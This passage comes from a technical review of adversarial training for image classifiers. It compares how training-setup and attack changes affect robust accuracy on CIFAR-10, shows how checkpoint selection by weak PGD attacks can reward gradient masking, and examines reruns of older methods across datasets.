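When a network's weights are averaged during training, a value of τ close to 1 averages them over many updates. On CIFAR-10 alone, the best τ raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 52.31%, a gain of 1.51 points (the paper's text gives 1.41). With extra images, the best gain was 0.73 points, and the largest τ tested reduced robustness. The averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the choice of checkpoint mattered less.

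### Attack changes beside setup changes

Gowal and colleagues found a spread of ±0.23 points between runs, so a difference must be at least that large to be meaningful. If this spread is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, and differences due to chance alone will usually be smaller than 0.65 points.

The table lists changes in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack or Gowal and colleagues' similarly strong tests. Each model was trained with PGD-AT unless its row is marked otherwise.

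| Change | Type | Source | Change in robust accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 500,000 images | Setup | Gowal and colleagues | +7.61 |
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | Setup | Pang and colleagues | +5.76 |
| Adam to SGD with momentum | Setup | Pang and colleagues | +4.47 |
| Cosine to stepped learning rate | Setup | Gowal and colleagues | +3.31 |
| Four attack steps to ten | Attack | Gowal and colleagues | +2.89 |
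| Budgets based on vulnerability (margin rule) | Attack | Fakorede and colleagues | +2.01 to +2.24 |
| Learned PGD settings (LAS-AT) | Attack | Jia and colleagues | +1.89 |
| Weight averaging | Setup | Gowal and colleagues | +1.51 |
| Attack assembled from components (A2) | Attack | Xu and colleagues | +1.32 |
| Budget from 8/255 to 9.6/255 | Attack | Gowal and colleagues | +1.01 |
| 400 epochs to 200 | Setup | Gowal and colleagues | +0.64 |
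| Ten attack steps to sixteen | Attack | Gowal and colleagues | +0.51 |
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | Setup | Gowal and colleagues | +0.08 |
| Evaluation-mode normalization in the attack | Setup | Pang and colleagues | −0.34 to +0.24 |
| Budget warm-up | Attack | Pang and colleagues | −0.34 to −0.03 |
| Cross-entropy to margin loss in the attack | Attack | Gowal and colleagues | −2.01 |
| Stopping soon after the first mistake (FAT) | Attack | Pang and colleagues | −2.55 to −1.91 |
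| GAIRAT's example weights | Weights | Kanai and colleagues, Fakorede and colleagues | −15.0 to −9.6 |

Five changes to the attack each raised robust accuracy by more than 0.65 points: using ten steps instead of four, using a slightly larger budget, setting budgets by vulnerability, and using either of the two learned attacks. Early stopping, the margin loss and GAIRAT's weights each lowered it by more than 0.65 points. Increasing the steps from ten to sixteen and warming up the budget each had effects within the noise.

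Even when a gain is larger than the noise, its cause can be unclear. As noted earlier, larger perturbations may explain part of the gains from vulnerability-based budgets and LAS-AT. A2's gain was measured against a PGD-AT baseline of 47.04%, more than five points below the one Pang and colleagues trained on the same architecture.

The 0.65-point threshold also applies only when both models have the same training setup apart from the attack. If the baseline figure comes from another paper, differences in weight decay, optimizer or schedule can have a larger effect than any gain the table shows from changing the attack.

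Several setup improvements together can produce a larger gain than any of those. On a WRN-34-20, Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 52.91% to 56.82% by combining TRADES, weight averaging, a smoother activation function and a larger batch. Of these, TRADES changes the attack's loss, but it added only 1.11 points by itself on their smaller network.

### Choosing a checkpoint with a weak attack

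In most experiments, researchers save the network's weights during training and keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD. This works if PGD misses about the same share of errors at every checkpoint. Suppose one checkpoint scores 53% under PGD and 49% under AutoAttack, while a later one with masked gradients scores 54% and 46%. Researchers using PGD would keep the later checkpoint, even though it is less robust. The same problem arises when they use PGD to choose a method's settings, and it favours methods that tend to mask gradients.

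Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, provide an extreme example. They used CIFAR-10 and a VGG-16 to compare two methods that try to enlarge each image's margin. The simple one, from 2018, needs no attack during training. It estimates the margin between the correct class y and a wrong class j from the logits and their gradients:

$$R=\frac{z_y(x)-z_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_y(x)-\nabla_x z_j(x)\|_1}$$

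For example, if the logit gap is 2 and the denominator is 40, the estimated margin is 0.05, or about 12.8/255. The training loss penalizes images whose estimated margin is too small.

The complex method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), uses FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, to search for a nearby point on the decision boundary. It begins with a burn-in of ordinary training, then applies an exponential penalty that is largest for the smallest margins. DyART also computes more accurately how a weight update will change the margin. Brooks and colleagues added parts of DyART to the simple method to see which ones mattered. The table shows the version of each method they selected for its accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy.

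| Method | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Simple, with burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| Simple, with burn-in and exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Simple, with FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The best simple version beats DyART by almost 16 points when tested with APGD alone. But it has almost no robustness under AutoAttack, while DyART keeps nearly all of its accuracy.

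Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential penalty improve robustness. The AutoAttack results barely support this, and the two additions may mostly have increased gradient masking. This may be because the simple method treats the denominator of R as a constant during the weight update, though the paper does not test this. The network can then lower its loss by widening the logit gap, even if the slope grows just as much and the real margin stays the same. Very large logit gaps also make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

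The researchers attribute DyART's result to its more accurate margin gradient, which fits this explanation. They left out the weight averaging and ten million generated images used in the original DyART recipe, so neither can account for its lead. But they tested only one architecture, reported no repeated runs and did not train a PGD-AT baseline.

The simplest protection is to run a stronger attack on a few promising checkpoints, using validation images kept out of the final test. Gowal and colleagues also call for stronger attacks during validation. Wang and Liu chose checkpoints by PGD-20 to keep AutoAttack out of training, but with separate validation images they could use AutoAttack both to choose checkpoints and to run the final test, without contaminating the test.

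### Older methods under one recipe

In 2020, Rice and colleagues argued that PGD-AT could match newer methods just by keeping the best checkpoint. Later reruns suggest that this was nearly right. In 2026, Wang and colleagues reported three runs each of PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and Consistency-AT. These are the average accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Dataset and network | PGD-AT | TRADES | MART | Consistency-AT | Best minus worst, points |
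|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 46.74% | 47.62% | 46.70% | 47.72% | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 50.96% | 51.88% | 50.89% | 50.83% | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 25.02% | 24.51% | 25.00% | 25.39% | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 27.27% | 27.71% | 27.97% | 27.74% | 0.70 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 17.07% | 16.60% | 17.18% | 17.60% | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 20.00% | 20.02% | 21.07% | 20.64% | 1.07 |

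The four methods were never much more than a point apart, and the spread for a single method was between ±0.12 and ±0.42. No method came first in every row. Under PGD-10, the gap between the best and worst methods was larger, at 1.3 to 2.8 points, mostly because MART did well on that test.

On CIFAR-10, TRADES seems to have a real advantage over PGD-AT. It led by about 0.9 points on both networks in these reruns and by 1.1 in the experiments of Gowal and colleagues. When Pang and colleagues trained two larger networks with the same weight decay and normalization mode for both methods, TRADES led by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it led by at most 0.44 points, and with a ResNet-18 it trailed by about half a point on both datasets.

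RAAT, the newer method in the 2026 paper, improved only slightly on these baselines under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, its best version beat the best older method by 0.22 points on each network. On Tiny ImageNet with the WRN-28-10, the gain was 1.05 points, much larger than the spread between runs.

Figures collected from other papers are a much weaker basis for ranking methods. For CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues list the reweighting method MAIL with 60.74% clean accuracy and 22.44% under AutoAttack in one table, and with 46.50% and 16.70% in another. The tables name slightly different versions of an 18-layer residual network, but that difference is unlikely to explain a 14-point gap in clean accuracy. Different training setups are a more likely cause.

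### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers differ more in how they train models than in how they test them. Wang and Liu, and Wang and colleagues, both average their own results over three runs and test with AutoAttack, but their CIFAR-10 baseline scores are identical, so the two papers count as one source. Brooks and colleagues also test with AutoAttack, but they depart from the usual training recipe by using a cosine learning rate. Hou and Liu also depart from it, by using low weight decay.

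Copying published training settings doesn't guarantee the same result. Wang and Liu took the training length and learning-rate schedule for their baseline experiments from Pang and colleagues, and used the same batch size, weight decay and attack. Their PGD-AT model reached 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a spread of ±0.37 points, compared with 48.51% in the original. The listed settings don't explain the 1.77-point difference, so researchers need to rerun the baseline in their own code even when they copy its settings.

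### Beyond CIFAR-10 and convolutional networks

Every figure in the comparison of attack and setup changes comes from a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets. The 2026 reruns also cover Tiny ImageNet, which has smaller images and fewer classes than ImageNet.

Findings don't always carry over between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though the evidence from ImageNet is limited. Balaji and colleagues' adaptive budgets had little effect on the robustness of their wide CIFAR-10 network but lowered their ImageNet model's robustness by 13 points at the largest test budget. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) found that smooth activation functions made ImageNet models more robust. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues saw a clear benefit from only one of these functions, and the ranking of the others changed when they added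 extra images.

The evidence is thinner still for transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The studies by Pang, Gowal, Brooks, Wang and their colleagues trained only convolutional networks, so they can't show how these settings affect a transformer. Even the choice of optimizer may not carry over, because transformers usually train with AdamW, a variant of Adam that gave the lowest robust accuracy of the six optimizers Pang and colleagues tried on a ResNet-18.
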